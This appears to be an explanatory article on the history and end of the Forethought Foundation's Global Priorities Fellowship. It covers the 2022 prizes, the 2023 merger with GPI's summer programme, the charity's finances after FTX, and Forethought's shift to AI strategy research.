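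Halperin has not abandoned the argument. In March 2026 he discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). It still seems right that a widely shared boom would raise rates. But the confident inference in 2023 that low rates meant transformative AI was far off now depends on how widely investors expect the gains to be shared.

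The fellowship's contribution to this paper is unclear. Halperin is on the Forethought Foundation's 2022 list, but Chow and Mazlish are not. The authors thanked the Institute for Humane Studies and a fund at MIT for money, and Trammell for his comments. Maresca later thanked Trammell, Halperin and Mazlish for their comments. The foundation may have helped these economists meet, but people working on so small a subject would probably have met anyway.

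### The 2022 prizes

GPI and the foundation announced their joint *Prizes in Global Priorities Research* on 25 April 2022. Russell won the prize for best overall paper with his reply to the arguments for fanaticism. Heikkinen won the student prize in philosophy, and Danny Bressler won the student prize in economics. Bressler had estimated in "The Mortality Cost of Carbon" that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause about one extra death by 2100. The top prize was worth £3,000 and the student prizes £2,000 each, according to GPI.

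These choices are evidence of openness. The foundation helped award a prize to a student who had argued against its own director, and GPI then published his essay in the same series as the paper he was criticising. Russell had also attacked an argument that many longtermists would like to be sound.

But Heikkinen was a friendly critic. He addressed his conclusion to "those of us who do care about the future", and he advised longtermists on how to defend their view. Russell showed that an argument for fanaticism fails, but fanaticism could still be true. The prizes therefore show that the two organisations welcomed criticism of their arguments, though a critic who thought the whole field a waste of money would have tested this more.

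Rewarding a finished paper is also easier than funding a critic for years without knowing what they will write. Any graduate student could enter the student prizes, but both main winners were past or current fellows. That may only be because few students worked on these questions, but it also means that the same organisations were choosing whom to support and whose work to praise. The fellows did not always agree, and Maresca disagreed with Halperin. The foundation doesn't seem to have published how many critics it turned down, which would help show whether its funding favoured agreement.

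## How the fellowship ended

The Global Priorities Fellowship merged into a summer scheme in Oxford in 2023. The merged programme paused for 2024, and the institute that hosted it closed in July 2025. The Forethought Foundation doesn't seem to have announced the fellowship's end, and nobody involved has published a reason, so any explanation is an inference from dates, accounts and what those people did next.

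### The merger

The new programme, the Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship, combined the foundation's fellowship with the Early Career Conference Programme of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). It ran from 12 June to 7 July 2023, and applications closed on 15 January, according to PhilEvents' *Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship*. Graduate students still received £5,000 but now had to spend four weeks in Oxford.

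Each fellow worked with a supervisor on a proposal for a new research project. At a closing workshop the fellows presented their proposals to one another, and GPI encouraged them to continue the research at home and to meet their supervisor again within the year. Everyone was due to return for a reunion the following June. Fellows who had finished their project by then could present it at GPI's workshop, where there was a prize for the best paper.

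Previously, a student anywhere in the world could take the stipend and spend little time in Oxford. Under the new rules, a student who couldn't come because they had to teach in June or look after a child got neither the visit nor the money. The second year of funding also seems to have been dropped. When the Global Priorities Institute later described the merged programme, it mentioned a single stipend and didn't mention coaching. It said that former fellows could apply but would usually not receive another payment. If the second year was dropped, the most a new fellow could get fell from £10,000 to £5,000.

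The merger opened the four-week programme to master's students, who had previously been excluded. Students whose own departments had nobody working on global priorities may also have gained more from a month of supervision than from a second £5,000. But supervision limits how many people a programme can take, and the merged programme was probably smaller than the old fellowship. The foundation had named 37 fellows in 2022 (36 students and a postdoc, who got no stipend), while GPI's summer programme had 26 participants the year before.

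### From 2024 to the closure of GPI

GPI ran no fellowship programme in 2024 and did not explain why. It said the next one would probably run from 15 June to 10 July 2025.

In the meantime the foundation itself ended. In mid-2024 MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought, a research group that studies how to navigate a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI. They built it out of the old foundation to get operations going, and kept the name because they considered about 500 others and liked none better. They regarded it as a new project whose links to the foundation were mainly legal and administrative, and later confirmed that the foundation's past activities, including its fellowship programmes, had ended. *Nonprofits*, a page on MacAskill's website, dates the foundation from 2018 to 2024. The EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* gives the same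 dates but relies partly on MacAskill's site, so it adds little support.

It is unclear whether the 2025 programme took place. GPI expected the Forethought Foundation to provide the stipends but marked them "to be confirmed", and the foundation had since wound down. GPI also gave two different dates for when applications would open, and one of them, autumn or winter 2025, was after the programme was due to end. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, three weeks after the programme's planned last day. *History of GPI*, published by the institute, mentions a successful summer fellowship but does not give the years it ran or the reason GPI closed.

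The 2025 programme probably didn't happen, which would make the 2023 fellows the last. GPI was closing, so it would have been odd for it to start a programme that promised fellows a reunion and a workshop a year later, and neither GPI nor Forethought seems to have published a list of 2025 fellows. The accounts of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the charity that housed Forethought, are inconclusive. Its fund for GPI spent only £4,213 in the year to June 2025, less than one stipend, but the University of Oxford or another donor could have paid instead. Forethought could also have paid, since it had left the charity on 28 February and its later spending would not appear in these accounts.

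### Possible reasons

Overlap with the Global Priorities Institute's (GPI) programme is a good explanation of the merger. The two schemes were already admitting people together by 2022, and GPI described both as intended to create a community of early-career researchers and support their careers. Running them separately duplicated work for two small organisations.

Overlap cannot explain why the merged programme stopped, since the merger had removed the overlap. The merger also made the fellowship depend on GPI. Before it, the foundation could have paid students whether or not GPI had supervisors free that summer. After 2023, there were no stipends in a year when no programme ran in Oxford.

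Funding problems are a possible but less straightforward explanation. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, along with the FTX Foundation, a large donor to effective altruism. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) received £2,766,546 from the FTX Foundation in the year to June 2023 and £1,478,708 the year before. It later paid £3,340,021 to settle with the bankruptcy estate and cut planned spending on projects affected by the collapse. It did not say whether Forethought was one of them.

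The charity's accounts for 2021 to 2025 show how much the Forethought fund had in Britain.

| Year to June | Income | Spending | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £2,000 | £625,000 | £769,000 |
| 2022 | £1,094,000 | £1,964,000 | −£101,000 |
| 2023 | £1,542,000, plus £1,316,000 transferred | £1,733,000 | £1,025,000 |
| 2024 | −£148,000 | £600,000 | £277,000 |
| 2025 | £257,000 | £381,000 | £153,000 |

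The charity deducted its central costs from each project's income, so income could be negative. Forethought received the £1,316,000 in a swap with the Centre for Effective Altruism, another project of the same charity. The Centre gave Forethought funds held in Britain and received an equal sum held by the charity's American sister organisation, so the swap brought Forethought no new money. The table therefore leaves out whatever Forethought had in the United States.

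The foundation could still have afforded a fellowship after FTX collapsed. In June 2023, seven months later, stipends for 36 students, as many as in the 2022 cohort, would have cost at most £180,000. That was less than a fifth of the balance of its British fund, though the foundation also had staff and other work to pay for. Other donors were still giving. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £278,488 for the foundation's work promoting academic research on global priorities. The grant reportedly dates from April 2023. Open Philanthropy's own description is undated, but the exchange rate it used, about $1.25 to the pound, is consistent with that month and several others.

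MacAskill later wrote that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had not funded Forethought. He presumably meant the new group, because the Open Philanthropy grant went to the old foundation.

The evidence for a shortage of money is stronger for 2024. The Forethought fund's income, after central charges, was negative in the year to June 2024, and its balance fell by almost three-quarters. The foundation might well have hesitated to promise stipends. But it still spent about £600,000 that year, so it had some choice about what to cut.

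At about the same time, in November 2023, the charity's trustees decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations and eventually wind the charity down. The decision came too late to have caused the merger, but it could have affected plans for 2024, because applications for a summer programme would normally have been open that winter. Moving out of the charity takes staff time, and Forethought did not finish doing so until February 2025.

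Having to leave the charity does not seem to have been a serious obstacle to running a fellowship. The Centre for the Governance of AI, another of the charity's projects that had to leave, increased the number of people on its summer and winter fellowships from 30 to 39 over the same period, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK). Forethought was also recruiting researchers and a new executive director while it prepared to leave.

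MacAskill's turn to AI strategy is the most convincing explanation for the end of the foundation's involvement. In 2023 he wrote in *William_MacAskill’s Quick takes* that he would spend the next year researching global priorities, especially in light of the "astonishing (and terrifying)" recent developments in AI. He also planned to leave the charity's board, and did so that September. The charity's summary of Forethought's work for the year to June 2023 covers book promotion, media work and research on AI governance, but omits the fellowship, although fellows were in Oxford that month. During the following year, Forethought explored the transition to superintelligent AI and then adopted it as its "new central focus".

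The change lasted, and MacAskill now describes his work as "AGI Preparedness", which means working out what challenges rapid progress in AI might bring and what to do about them beforehand. His page on Forethought's website lists five articles he published between late February and April 2026, three of which have AI or AGI in the title.

The case for funding doctoral students is also weaker if advanced AI may come soon. When Forethought introduced itself in early 2025, its founders thought AI might do most AI research and development within two to eight years. A student who began a four-year doctorate in 2024 would finish in 2028, and might need several more years to become an established researcher. On the founders' timeline, much of that student's research could come too late to help.

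This explanation does not account for the merger, which came before Forethought had settled on AI. And the fellowship could have switched to AI instead of closing, since some fellows were already doing useful work on it. Halperin and his co-authors, for example, published their argument about interest rates within a year or so of his becoming a fellow, when he was not yet a professor.

Overlap probably led to the merger, after which the fellowship was no longer separate. The foundation then lost interest in running it as its leaders moved to AI, and GPI closed before it could clearly revive the programme. Tighter funding may have made the decision easier, and the restructuring probably mattered least. But GPI's reasons for skipping 2024 and for closing are unknown, and either could change this account. For example, if GPI had too few staff to supervise fellows in 2024, MacAskill's change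 of interests would explain less.

### What Forethought does instead

The fellowship had spread its money thinly over many students and subjects, whereas Forethought planned to stay small and hire from the handful of people with the best records on hard questions about the future of AI. Its senior researchers could choose what to work on, but within a much narrower field than the fellowship's. At its launch, Forethought had two wealthy donors and enough money to last until about March 2026 at its existing size. It was looking for another $1–2 million, partly to hire more researchers.

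The cost of stipends shows what the choice involves. In the year to June 2024, the charity that housed Forethought spent £10,513,046 on an average of 109 staff, including pensions and social security:

£10,513,046 ÷ 109 = £96,450 each.

At that rate, £180,000 would pay for 36 students' stipends or slightly less than two full-time employees. Two experienced researchers could easily be the better choice for making progress on a few urgent questions, because they would produce far more in a year than £5,000 is likely to add to a student's work. The 36 stipends would be better for interesting academics across economics and philosophy in a new field, because some of the students will go on to teach and supervise others. Forethought's choice makes sense for its own aims, but it also gives up much of what the foundation had set out to do.

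Forethought's researchers still help newcomers. Three of them, Davidson, Fin Moorhouse and Mia Taylor, offer to mentor people through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, according to MATS's *Forethought*. Each participant meets a mentor once a week. Research experience and a knowledge of philosophy or economics are welcome but not essential, so some of the students who once applied for the fellowship would be good candidates.

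The subjects are different, however, because the mentors want projects on AI strategy, such as whether people could pay misaligned AI to help them, or when to hand power to AI that is more capable than humans. Someone who, like Trammell, wanted to study charitable trusts that grow for centuries would have to find support elsewhere.
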